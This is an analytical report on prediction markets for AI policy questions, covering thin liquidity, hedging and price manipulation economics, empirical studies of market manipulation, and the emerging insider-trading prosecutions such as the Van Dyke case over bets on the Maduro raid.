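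Among the AI contracts, trading volume was highest on questions that a company would answer with an announcement within days. Legislators and journalists would most want forecasts on questions such as whether Congress will act or whether Washington will change its export rules, but the platforms' prices on those questions rest on hardly any trading. I would put no weight on the price of the licensing contract.

 

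That is a judgement about one contract with four traders. Anyone who quotes such a price can print the trading volume next to it so readers can judge for themselves.

### How accurate the prices are on AI

The accuracy figures closest to AI policy don't measure how well markets forecast it. *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that traders correctly predicted the direction of Nvidia's share price nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of markets, and then missed the fall in October. A share price is easy to forecast shortly before the deadline because it is public all day, whereas traders can't watch a bill or an export order approach its outcome in that way. Le's calibration figures for politics don't separate out AI.

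The June contracts on Fable 5 are a small test of the markets' accuracy. The three Polymarket prices from about 14 June have an average Brier score of 0.15, and the three Kalshi prices from 17 June average 0.17. Both are better than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would score. But this record is too short to show skill, because all six prices depended on a single event, Fable 5's return. If it had come back one day earlier, on 30 June, Kalshi's score would have been 0.12.

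Le's figures imply that an event priced at 40 cents has a true chance of 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need close to 300 independent events, all priced near 40 cents. Polymarket's 2026 set has about five bills related to AI, if those on self-driving cars, deepfakes and data centres count. At that rate, collecting 300 would take 60 years.

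Researchers could shorten the wait by fitting one curve to contracts at every price, as Le did, and by pooling AI with other technology policy. They would have to count all the deadlines on one event as a single forecast, as Fan and colleagues did, because otherwise the Fable 5 contracts alone would count as ten separate results. They would also need to record each price at a fixed time, such as a month before the deadline, and separate prices set by trades from quotes that no one accepted. A public collection of Kalshi contracts on Hugging Face, a site where people share data and AI models, includes prices, volumes and rules, which would supply some of the data.

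The test should also compare the market with a sensible baseline. Most bills never become law, so a forecaster who gives every AI bill a 5% chance would probably score well without knowing anything about AI. The market's prices are worth consulting on AI bills only if they score better than that forecaster.

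## What outside stakes do to a price

Contracts on AI policy have too short a record to judge by past accuracy, so their reliability has to be judged largely by who trades them and why. Some traders have a stake outside the market. A company that would lose money under a new rule may hedge by buying Yes as insurance. A lobbyist who wants the rule to look inevitable may manipulate the price, buying Yes to raise the number that newspapers quote. Both purchases raise the price, but hedgers stop buying when the insurance becomes too expensive, whereas manipulators may continue until the price reaches their target or their money runs out.

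### Hedging

Suppose the government is considering a ban on exporting a certain chip, and every trader correctly puts the chance at 30%. A supplier worth $10 million would lose $2 million if the ban took effect. It can buy Yes contracts at a price π. Each contract makes 1 − π dollars if the ban happens and loses π dollars if it doesn't. An extra dollar matters more to the supplier after it has lost $2 million. Economists call the value of one extra dollar marginal utility and write it u′(w) for someone with wealth w. The supplier gains from buying more contracts until

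p(1 − π)u′(w₁) = (1 − p)πu′(w₀),

where p is the chance of the ban, w₁ is the supplier's wealth if the ban happens and w₀ is its wealth if it doesn't. The economists Rothschild and Sethi (2014), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, use the same condition to infer what traders believe from the positions they hold. Solving it for the price gives

π = p·u′(w₁) / [p·u′(w₁) + (1 − p)·u′(w₀)].

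The price is therefore a probability that weights each outcome by its marginal utility. With logarithmic utility, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assumed, marginal utility is 1/w, so a dollar is worth 1.25 times as much to the supplier at $8 million as at $10 million. The weighted chance of a ban is 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375, and the weighted chance of no ban is 0.7. Dividing 0.375 by the total of 1.075 gives 0.349. The supplier will therefore pay up to about 35 cents for a contract that is worth 30 cents on average, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

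At 30 cents the supplier would insure itself completely, buying two million contracts for $600,000 and ending up with $9.4 million whatever the government did. At 32 cents it would buy only about 1.1 million contracts, and at 35 cents it would buy none.

The market price reaches 35% only if everyone setting it is as exposed as the supplier. If someone with no outside stake will sell, the price will be lower. With logarithmic utility and shared beliefs, the formula still gives the market price if w₁ and w₀ are the combined wealth of everyone trading. If unexposed traders have as much money as the supplier, the price is about 32%. If they have nine times as much, it is 30.4%, which no reader would distinguish from 30%.

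Some traders have the opposite stake. A company that would be 20% richer after the ban would value Yes at only 26 cents, so it would hedge by buying No. Hedges on the two sides cancel if they are about equally large, but nobody can tell from the price whether they are.

For most investors the effect is tiny. Rothschild and Sethi recall election day in 2004, when leaked exit polls wrongly pointed to a defeat for George W. Bush. The contract on Bush fell from about 55 to 30 cents, and futures on the S&P 500 index fell 1%. When the error became clear, the contract rose to 95 cents and the futures rose 1.5%. Those moves suggest that a Bush defeat would have made a holder of the whole index about 2% to 4% poorer. If the chance of defeat was 45%, the formula puts that holder's price for a contract on a Bush defeat between 45.6 and 46 cents. Hedging therefore distorts a price by several points only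 when traders with large, concentrated stakes dominate the market. That could happen in a contract on chip exports, where a few suppliers have much more at stake than anyone else.

Hedging also requires a trader who dislikes risk. A large company with many shareholders might care only about expected profit. In that case u′ is the same in both outcomes, and the company's price equals the probability.

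A company would usually push the price in opposite directions depending on whether it was hedging or manipulating the market. In the invented contract on a law overriding state AI laws, an AI company that would profit from the law could hedge by buying No, which pays out if the law fails. To make the law look inevitable, it would instead buy Yes, and if the law failed it would lose both the bet and the profit the law would have brought. Knowing which outcome a trader wants is therefore not enough to work out whether the price is too high or too low.

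### The cost of moving a price

Rothschild and Sethi (2015) describe a paradox in which rich partisans have more to gain from distorting market forecasts when the public thinks those forecasts are accurate. In elections, a higher price on a candidate may keep donations coming in and supporters hopeful. In Congress, a low price on a bill might persuade members and journalists not to spend time on it.

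The cost of moving a price is easiest to work out in a market that uses a logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. An automated market maker always offers to trade, at a price that rises as people buy. Whoever sets up the market chooses a number b, which determines the market's depth. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, describes the rule as a payment for changing the forecast. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ receives b·ln(p′/p) if the event happens and b·ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative amount is a loss.

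Let b be $5,000, and suppose a manipulator wants to move a bill from 18% to 40%:

- If the bill passes, the manipulator gains 5,000 × ln(0.40/0.18), or about $3,990.
- If the bill fails, the manipulator loses 5,000 × ln(0.82/0.60), or about $1,560. This is also the price of the contracts, and the manipulator pays it at the start.
- If 18% was right, the average result is 0.18 × $3,990 − 0.82 × $1,560, a loss of about $560.

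The manipulator buys about 5,550 Yes contracts at an average of 28 cents. At a true chance of 18%, they are worth about $1,000, which is $560 less than the manipulator paid.

Someone who knows that the chance is 18% can buy No until the price is back there, and will make the $560 on average. But No contracts on an unlikely bill are expensive, so the corrector has to put up more money than the manipulator did. The table repeats the calculation for price moves of different sizes, always starting from a correct price of 18%.

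| Price moved from 18% to | Manipulator pays at the start | Manipulator loses on average | Corrector must put up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | $315 | $37 | $1,230 |
| 30% | $790 | $190 | $2,550 |
| 40% | $1,560 | $560 | $3,990 |
| 60% | $3,590 | $1,860 | $6,020 |

Small pushes are cheap because the average loss grows roughly with the square of the move. Correcting them also earns little. A trader who corrects a five-point push ties up $1,230 to make $37, a return of 3%. If the contract settles in a year and the platform pays no interest, a safe investment at 4% would earn more. A trader who already owns Yes contracts can correct an upward push without new money by selling them, but only up to the number they own.

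If nobody reacts, the manipulator can also get the $1,560 back, minus fees, by selling the contracts back to the market maker. The pricing formula works the same way in both directions, so the market maker will buy them for exactly what the manipulator paid.

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so the cost of moving a price depends on what other traders are offering, not on a fixed parameter b. When a market maker sees a large purchase, it can immediately withdraw its offers, which makes the price easier to move, or post new ones within seconds, which makes it harder. A manipulator who wants to sell again has to find buyers, and loses at least the spread.

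The order book for Polymarket's contract on congressional review of AI-chip exports held $57 of liquidity when Struct looked at it before the midterms. If all of that was offers to sell Yes, at the same average price of 28 cents as in the example, the manipulator could buy everything for $57 instead of $1,560. If the true chance was 18%, the manipulator would lose about $20 on average on the roughly 200 contracts. A trader who corrected the price could expect to make about the same amount, but would have to read the bill, judge its prospects and wait until the end of December.

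The manipulator might not need to buy anything, since a higher bid alone can raise a displayed midpoint. The bid costs money only if someone accepts it. If another trader sold the manipulator 100 contracts at 40 cents each when they were worth 18 cents each, the manipulator would lose $22.

### The case that manipulators improve prices

Hanson has long argued that manipulators are good for prediction markets. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) starts from a standard model of financial markets by the economist Albert Kyle, in which some traders know something about the event, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker who can't tell them apart sets the price from their combined orders. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price close to a target. The other traders know that the manipulator exists but are unsure of the target.

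In this model, the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices. If everyone expects a lobby group to push the price of a bill up by ten points, they subtract ten points from what they see, which cancels the push. Only the unpredictable part of the push has an effect. The group sometimes pushes by more or less than ten points, and informed traders profit from the difference. The less predictable the manipulation, the more they profit, so more people have a reason to become informed. The price can then be more accurate on average than it would have been without the manipulator.

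In the example above, suppose it costs $400 of someone's time to find out how likely the bill is. If the price is already close to 18%, nobody can recover the $400. If traders know that a manipulator has probably moved the price to 40%, the research is worth $560.

*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, goes further, arguing that rich manipulators with legislative aims would be good for markets on climate policy. It also argues that a real-money market open to almost anyone should become more accurate as more powerful interests are known to want to manipulate it. The model supports the weaker claim that manipulation can help, but only if the reward covers the cost of the research. On the chip contract, the manipulator's whole loss was $20, which is too little to pay for any research.

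Traders must also suspect manipulation before they will bet against it. When the market price on a bill jumps from 18% to 40%, a trader who doesn't know a lobby group is involved may reasonably assume that someone better informed has bought. In the model, the other traders know there is a manipulator, so they don't make this mistake, but traders in a real market on an AI bill may have to guess whether there is one.

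### When outside stakes destroy information

Chen and colleagues study this problem of trust with an example from public health. A health agency runs a market on how bad the flu season will be and buys vaccine according to the final price. A vaccine company knows something useful about the coming season, but it also earns more if the price is high, so other traders have to judge whether its purchases reflect what it knows.

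In one model, two people with private information trade once each under the logarithmic scoring rule. The first trader also receives a payment from outside the market that rises with the final price. If the second trader knows about this payment, the market can often still work, because the first trader can prove they are honest by making a trade that would be too expensive for a liar.

Suppose again that b = $5,000, and that a company's information puts the chance of a bad season at either 20% or 40%. The company would earn $1,000 more from the agency if the final price were 40%. If it believes 20%, it could pretend to believe 40% by moving the price there, which would cost it about $460 on average compared with trading honestly. Because that is less than $1,000, a purchase that moves the price to 40% convinces nobody. Moving the price to 51% would cost the pretender about $1,025, which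 is more than it would gain. A company that really believes 40% loses only about $120 by going to 51%. The second trader can therefore infer from a price of 51% that the company believes 40%, and moves the price back down. The final price then reflects everything the company knew.

Chen and colleagues call this a separating equilibrium, because companies with different information behave differently. It exists only under certain conditions, and even then there are also pooling equilibria, in which the company moves the price to the same level whatever it knows and the second trader learns nothing from the trade. Chen and colleagues argue that separating equilibria are more natural, partly because in many cases they give the two traders a higher combined payoff.

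The price is less informative when the second trader isn't sure whether the company has an outside stake. A price of 51% might come from a company with a stake that believes 40%, or from a trader without one who believes 51%. If the outside payment is large enough, no equilibrium reveals everything the first trader knows. The uncertainty also hurts honest traders, because others discount their purchases as possible manipulation.

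Hanson and Oprea's result is compatible with this one because the two models make different assumptions about who can get information. Hanson and Oprea let traders who have no stake pay for information of their own, so the manipulator's trades are just a source of profit for them. In Chen and colleagues' model, the person with the stake has some information that no one else can buy. Both cases occur in AI policy. Anyone can study a committee's calendar and its members' statements, so other traders can correct a lobbyist's false price on a bill. Only the company knows its own plans, and it often has the largest stake. Trading on such secrets raises further questions about accuracy and the law, but the loss of trust occurs even if the trading is legal.

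The effect also reaches people who don't trade. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran experiments in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When manipulators were in the market, managers underused the information still in the prices. Suspicion of manipulation had the same effect, and led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. A lawmaker who dismisses every price on an AI bill because a lobbyist might be behind it may be ignoring useful information, if the price contains any.

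### Markets that corrected themselves

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), the economist Colin Camerer tested manipulation at horse races, where all the bets on a race go into a pool and the odds depend on how much money is bet on each horse. He placed bets of $500 and $1,000, cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse with a similar one that had started at about the same odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Camerer suggests that some bettors took the large bet as a sign of information while others didn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. The effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

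Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter ran a laboratory experiment in 2006. As Chen and colleagues describe it, each subject received different private information about the value of an asset, and then they all traded it. In one version, half of the subjects earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. These subjects tried to raise prices, but the final prices were as accurate as when no one had a bonus, because the other subjects knew that manipulators were present and accepted trades at lower prices. The conditions were close to ideal for correcting manipulation, since everyone knew about the bonus, half of the traders had none, and the experimenters revealed the asset's value soon afterwards.

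In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who had to forecast an asset's value from market prices alone. The prices improved the outsiders' forecasts considerably, even though they reflected only part of what the traders knew. When the experimenters gave some traders a stake in those forecasts, the traders did try to manipulate the price. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) present laboratory evidence against the view that markets withstand such attempts. Porter worked on both this paper and the reassuring experiments, so the disagreement isn't simply between two camps of researchers.

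The longest record comes from election betting. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examined three markets. The first was TradeSports, the leading online market on the 2004 presidential election, with over $15 million of trading. The contract on Bush's re-election fell by 13 points in 14 minutes on 13 September, and from 54 to 10 in three minutes on 15 October. The company confirmed that a single investor caused the October fall. The price was statistically back to normal about three minutes after the selling ended in October and about 45 minutes after it ended in September. The October seller would have lost more than 10% by immediately buying the contracts back.

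Yet the seller may have got what they wanted, if the aim was attention. The October trades took about $20,000 and distorted the price for only three minutes, but newspapers and magazines across the country reported them. A full-page advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal*, which covered the story, would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied the New York betting market of 1880 to 1944. In 1916 people bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly on their own candidates, and newspapers regularly accused them of rigging the odds. Rhode and Strumpf used 3,701 daily prices and 46 such accusations to measure how prices moved around the time of the alleged attempts. After accusations against Republicans in presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about two cents and recovered the next day. After accusations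 against Democrats, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 cents over two days and then fell back.

The result was different when Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races to the presidential races. The price after an alleged Democratic manipulation was still above its earlier range five days later. The median accusation of full manipulation came four days before the vote, so some prices may still have been wrong on election day. A 1926 governor's race is a better comparison for an AI bill than a presidential race, since fewer people followed it.

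In these cases the researchers had to guess at the traders' motives, so one of them manipulated the Iowa Electronic Market himself in 2000. It had two kinds of contract on the presidential election, one on who would win the most votes and one on each candidate's vote share. Starting 110 days before the election, he made 11 purchases about ten days apart, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose the party. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and it was hard to rule out fresh news. The purchases totaled $3,116, about 2% of all the trading.

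The value of the contracts he bought rose by 4% within half an hour. Other traders undid half of the rise within two hours and all of it within twelve. On the days when he bought only one kind of contract, the price of the other kind hardly moved. Traders evidently recognised his purchases as noise. Both kinds depended on the same votes, so if traders had taken the purchases for news, they would have moved both prices.

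This is good evidence that attentive traders can correct a price quickly. But it covers one very well-publicised election, in which everyone could tell roughly what the price should be from frequent polls. Eleven trades are also too few to detect a small lasting effect, because election prices normally move by several cents a day.

### Markets that didn't

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested the same idea in 817 markets instead of one. They worked on Manifold, whose users could then turn their play money into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought Yes in one group until the price rose five points, bought No in another until it fell five points, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60.

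The average gap between the pushed-up and pushed-down markets was ten points at first, about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The gap narrowed fastest at the beginning, but more than half of it remained two months after a single purchase.

Their model suggests why prices might stay wrong. They simulated a market of 11 traders with different beliefs and pushed the price from 50% to 55%. As people traded against the push, the price moved only about 40% of the way back, because the traders had limited money and disliked risk, so they didn't bet enough to undo it. The price recovered even less when traders treated it as evidence and revised their beliefs towards it. When they fully adopted the price as their own belief, it didn't move back at all.

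The differences between markets fit the model. After a week, markets with at least the median number of traders had undone 33% of the push, compared with 17% for those with fewer. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find an independent forecast to compare, had undone 47%, against 23% for the others, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Rasooly and Rozzi warn that they didn't randomly assign these features, so some other property of the busier markets could explain the pattern.

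There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to Kalshi or Polymarket. No push cost more than about $2 at the exchange rate of the time, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that was more expensive to move. Traders in those markets also couldn't win cash. But when Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them, with four-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. Prices may have come back a little faster, but the pushed-up markets were still higher than the others on every day they measured.

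The sample is also closer to AI policy than any other in this literature, since many of the markets were about AI and how quickly it would develop. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets with fewer than ten traders because markets that small were unlikely to influence anyone. Polymarket's contract on congressional review of chip exports had four traders and would not have qualified, though its price did influence at least one website. The Manifold question on a federal law overriding state AI laws had 13 traders and would have qualified, but the average market in the sample had 27.

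Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, since a real manipulator could buy repeatedly and vary the amounts. They also suspect that a five-point push worked because the new price still looked plausible. The collapse on TradeSports from 54 to 10 looked absurd, and traders reversed it in minutes. A manipulator may therefore be most likely to succeed with a small push, such as raising a bill's market probability from 18% to 23% and leaving it there. That push was also the cheapest in the table, and traders would profit least from correcting it.

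### Two very large traders

A bigger market doesn't always prevent manipulation. Rothschild and Sethi obtained every transaction in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, then the largest exchange for that election. They found that one of the 6,300 accounts made more than a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney and lost $6.9 million.

On election day that trader posted bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30% of their $10 face value, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71%. Obama's price could not rise further until other traders had bought the whole block of offers. It hardly moved for hours, while his price on the British exchange Betfair rose. At 7:30pm Eastern time, buying the block would have taken more than $100,000, and traders couldn't get new money onto Intrade that quickly. The trader spent more than $375,000 over the next 90 minutes to keep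 the price in place, and stopped at about 9pm, just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls. Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's almost at once.

The trader may have been manipulating the price, or may simply have believed in Romney. Someone who only believed in Romney could have bought his contracts for consistently less on Betfair, though this isn't conclusive, since Betfair was expensive and awkward for Americans to use. Hedging is less likely. If shares had risen with the Republican's chances, as they did in 2004, a bet on Romney could have protected someone who was betting against the share market. But during the first debate, which went badly for Obama, his contract fell from about 71 to 65 cents and share futures fell slightly instead of rising. Rothschild and Sethi think the most plausible motive was political, to keep up donations, morale and turnout.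 They note that this cost much less than a campaign spends on other ways of doing so. They also doubt that it worked, because anyone could see that Intrade's prices differed from Betfair's, and people pointed this out on social media.

The largest trader of the 2024 election said he was betting for profit. In October, four accounts on Polymarket began placing very large bets on Donald Trump. They had bet $28 million when Polymarket announced that all four belonged to one French trader (Fortune, 2024). Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation and that the trader was acting on his personal views of the election, though the platform had an obvious interest in saying so. The trader, who used the name Théo, gave the same account to *The Wall Street Journal*, saying, "My intent is just making money" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He made about $40 million, according to *A mystery Polymarket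 trader bet major money that Trump would win* (Lake, 2024).

If that was the motive, it was not price manipulation. But people reading the price in October could not know the motive, and the money had the same effect regardless. Lake writes that the bets dramatically increased Trump's odds. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* reports that analysts disagreed about the episode. Those at the trading firm Presto thought it supported the view that prices reflect the available information, while those at the data company Kaiko thought the level of open interest pointed to a lack of liquidity. One bettor, whom The Block's summary does not identify, had just suffered huge slippage, meaning that the size of the bet worsened the price the bettor got.

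Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, use the complete record of transactions to settle part of this. They estimate Kyle's lambda, which measures how far the price moves when people buy a given amount more than they sell. It was about 0.518 in the market's early months and 0.01 by October, so the same purchase moved the price about a fiftieth as far. The October bets brought in many traders on the other side, and the market absorbed most of the pressure through more trading rather than an extreme price move.

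As Hanson and Oprea's argument implies, a large and famous trader attracted people who thought they could profit from a mistake. It is less clear that the resulting price was right, and Trump's victory doesn't settle that. A market with billions of dollars of trading is also weak evidence about how a market with $41 of trading would behave. Early in 2024, when the Polymarket contract was thinly traded, a purchase of the same size would have moved the price about fifty times as far, and even then the contract was traded much more than those on AI bills.

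### Whether traders would correct a price on AI policy

The evidence suggests that other traders are likely to undo a manipulation when three conditions hold. The market must be deep, so that moving the price costs the manipulator a lot and correcting it pays well. Traders must know who has an outside stake, or at least that someone does. And the contract must settle soon, so that traders who correct the price get their money back quickly. The Iowa and TradeSports markets of 2000 and 2004 were not very deep by today's standards, but they had frequent polls, constant attention and a fixed election date. An independent forecast may be nearly as useful as depth, judging by the Manifold questions that also appeared on Metaculus.

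Contracts on AI bills fall far short on depth and settle slowly. Outside stakes are only partly visible. Lobbying records and campaign donations make it fairly clear which companies want a federal law overriding state AI laws. But Polymarket's international customers trade from anonymous wallets, so nobody can tell whether one of those companies is behind a particular purchase. This is the uncertain case in Chen and colleagues' model, in which honest traders lose credibility along with the others.

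Contracts on chip exports do slightly better, because export decisions can come quickly and professional investors follow them. But hedging is a more serious concern there, since a few companies have so much at stake. By early June, about $5,300 had been traded in Kalshi's contract on Nvidia's H200. A supplier insuring even 1% of a $2 million loss would have needed 20,000 Yes contracts, which at 30 cents each would have cost $6,000, more than the total traded. A trader could therefore have set the price without meaning to mislead anyone.

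The June contracts on the return of Claude Fable 5 came closest to meeting the conditions. They had drawn 370 traders within two days, most of the deadlines were days or weeks away, and the dispute between Anthropic and the government was on the front pages. Someone trying to make an early return look likely would have faced many opponents who expected to be paid within the month. A trader could still have changed the outcome instead of the price, but few people had the power to do that. These contracts were about when a company would restore a product, however, and in the market on whether Congress would limit chip exports, $57 was probably enough to move the price wherever a trader wanted.

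## Insider trading cases and the law behind them

The contracts on Claude Fable 5's return had enough traders to resist price manipulation, but those traders had less protection against someone at Anthropic or the Commerce Department who already knew the date. Such a person has inside information, meaning important facts that the public doesn't have, and can profit at other traders' expense without manipulating the price.

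Federal prosecutors brought the first criminal cases over insider trading on prediction markets in April and May 2026, and the first trial began in December. One case concerns a military raid and the other a list of popular Google searches. The legal questions in both cases also affect whether an official who bets on an unannounced chip export order commits a crime.

### Rule 180.1 and the right to trade on what you know

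The CFTC's Rule 180.1 is the main federal rule against fraud in commodity markets. It bars anyone from intentionally or recklessly using deception in connection with a swap, a futures contract or the sale of a commodity. King & Spalding's *New Trick, Same Crime?* (2026) explains that the agency modelled the rule on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission uses against insider trading in shares.

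Under paragraph (b) of the rule, traders don't have to disclose non-public information merely because it could move the price, unless their silence would make something they have said misleading (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, 2026). Trading on a secret is therefore not unlawful in itself. Prosecutors have to show that the trader obtained or used the secret deceptively, usually by breaking a duty of confidence to its source.

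The limit exists because commodity markets largely serve people who trade on knowledge of their own business. A grain company that is about to buy a million tonnes of wheat knows that its purchases will raise the price. If it had to announce the plan before buying futures, other traders would push the price up first and the hedge would be useless. Similarly, a chipmaker that knows how many of its orders come from China can buy contracts that pay if the US government bans those sales, without disclosing its orders. An analyst who phones forty congressional offices and counts the votes for an AI bill can trade on the count.

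Securities law instead starts from the duty executives owe to their company's shareholders. When executives trade the company's shares, the people on the other side already own shares or are about to. Lawyers call this the classical theory of insider trading. Under the misappropriation theory, a person who receives information in confidence and secretly trades on it deceives the source. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that event contracts have no shareholders, so the classical duty protects nobody. A contract on an AI bill, for example, is not tied to any company.

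That leaves the misappropriation theory, under which the victim is the employer or agency that trusted the trader, not the people who sold the contract and lost money. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court said that someone who tells the source about a planned trade hasn't deceived it. An AI company that let its staff bet on release dates would therefore remove the main ground for prosecuting them, though outsiders would lose just as much money.

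A trader who can control the event raises a separate problem, which Levin and colleagues call structural risk. In May 2025 Kalshi fined and suspended a user who had traded on his own candidacy for office. According to King & Spalding, a CFTC advisory of 25 February 2026 said this might have broken Rule 180.1 as a manipulative scheme. The candidate could make the event happen or stop it after placing the bet, though he hadn't taken anyone's secret, because his plans were his own. The advisory also described a video editor who had traded on a YouTube channel and had probably seen its videos before they came out, which is a more ordinary case of misappropriation.

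Kalshi can punish such trades whether or not they break the law, because its customers agree to its rules. It suspended Mark Moran, a Senate candidate, for trading on contracts tied to his own campaign. Moran sued for $15 million in federal court in Virginia, and Kalshi asked the court to dismiss the suit on 30 November 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets*). Levin and colleagues note that some platforms forbid trades that the CFTC and the Justice Department probably could not prosecute. A CFTC regulation also bars staff at licensed exchanges from trading on, or passing on, what they learn through their work.

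### The ban on trading on government information

Federal law is stricter about government secrets. In 2010 Congress made it a crime for federal employees to trade futures or swaps for personal gain using non-public information from their jobs. It later extended the ban to members of Congress, their staff and the courts. Lawyers call the ban the Eddie Murphy rule, after the 1983 film *Trading Places*, in which Murphy's character uses a stolen government crop report to make a fortune in orange juice futures.

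Under this ban, prosecutors must show that the employee traded for personal gain on information that came from the job, that the government hadn't released and that might affect the price. They don't have to show that the employee deceived anyone. Related provisions cover outsiders who trade on an official's tip and anyone who steals government information to trade on it. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), neither the Justice Department nor the CFTC had charged anyone with insider trading under these provisions before April 2026.

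These provisions all apply to futures, options and swaps, so they cover event contracts only if those contracts count as one of these. The appeals courts disagree on whether they do. If an event contract is only a bet, an official who buys one has not broken this particular law.

Two other federal laws don't depend on the answer, but recent court decisions have narrowed both. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to take money or property by deception, and secret business information can count as property. In July 2025, the federal appeals court in New York reversed the conviction of Nathan Chastain, who had traded digital collectibles using his employer's secrets. According to King & Spalding, prosecutors there must now show that the secret had commercial value to the company that kept it. The other law forbids converting government property to private use. In 2022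 the same court threw out convictions under that law over leaked plans for Medicare payment rates, because the plans were not "property" or a "thing of value". The court added that confidential government information could qualify in other circumstances.

### Van Dyke and the Maduro contracts

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, 38, was a master sergeant in the Army's special forces at Fort Bragg and had signed agreements never to reveal classified information about military operations. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, around 8 December 2025 he began working on the plan to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and around 26 December he opened a Polymarket account. Skadden adds that he allegedly used a VPN to reach Polymarket's offshore platform.

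Prosecutors say Van Dyke then made 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January, spending $33,934. He bought only Yes contracts, on whether by 31 January US forces would be in Venezuela, the US would invade, Maduro would be out of power, or the president would invoke war powers. American forces seized Maduro before dawn on 3 January. Van Dyke's alleged profit was $409,881, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). He paid less than 8 cents for every dollar he collected, so other traders evidently thought a raid that month was very unlikely.

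The Justice Department also alleges a cover-up. Van Dyke withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and sent most of his proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account. On 6 January, after the press had reported unusual trading in the contracts, he asked Polymarket to delete his account and falsely claimed to have lost access to his email.

The Justice Department announced the indictment on 23 April 2026. Three counts fall under the Commodity Exchange Act: using government information for personal gain, stealing it, and commodities fraud. Each carries up to 10 years in prison. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years, and an unlawful monetary transaction up to 10. The CFTC filed a parallel civil case. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty.

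His lawyers tried to have the charges dismissed. At a hearing on 7 October, Daniela Manzi told the court, "This is gambling, not hedging," and argued that a swap must be directly connected to an economic outcome. Judge Margaret Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Prosecutors had argued that the contracts were "inherently economic", and therefore swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Ohio and Tennessee (Tupikova (2026), in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

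The CFTC also opposed dismissal, with the judge's permission (Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*). The agency needs event contracts to count as swaps, both to shield Kalshi from state gambling law and to punish insider trading. A broad win for the states would therefore weaken the law against insider trading unless Congress replaced it.

Garnett told the lawyers that the alleged core crime was an official's misuse of classified information and that "The swap is just part of it." That seems to describe the wrong accurately, but the three commodities counts, as the Justice Department has framed them, still appear to require a swap. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the attempt to dismiss the case failed and that Garnett left the swap question for trial.

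The defence also attacked the wire fraud count. Zach Intrater, another of Van Dyke's lawyers, asked who would receive restitution and said nobody could ever work it out. The question is less difficult under the misappropriation theory, which treats the government as the deceived party and does not involve the traders who lost money. Garnett pointed out that everyone on Polymarket has to agree not to use inside information. This could matter beyond this case, because if breaking a promise to a platform were enough for fraud, the platforms' own rules would in effect become criminal law. The prosecutors rely on the more familiar duty in Van Dyke's nondisclosure agreements.

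Jury selection began on 7 December 2026 in the first insider-trading trial over a prediction market, with opening statements expected the next day. The defendant, Van Dyke, had objected to being tried in New York (ABC News, *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*, 2026). His lawyers planned to argue that people did not widely regard such bets by military personnel as illegal or improper. Prosecutors asked the judge to limit this argument unless Van Dyke could show that he knew of other bets at the time and that they shaped his view of the rules. They called the crime "not novel" in their filings, arguing that he had promised to keep information secret and then used it to make money (Fisher, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*, 2026).

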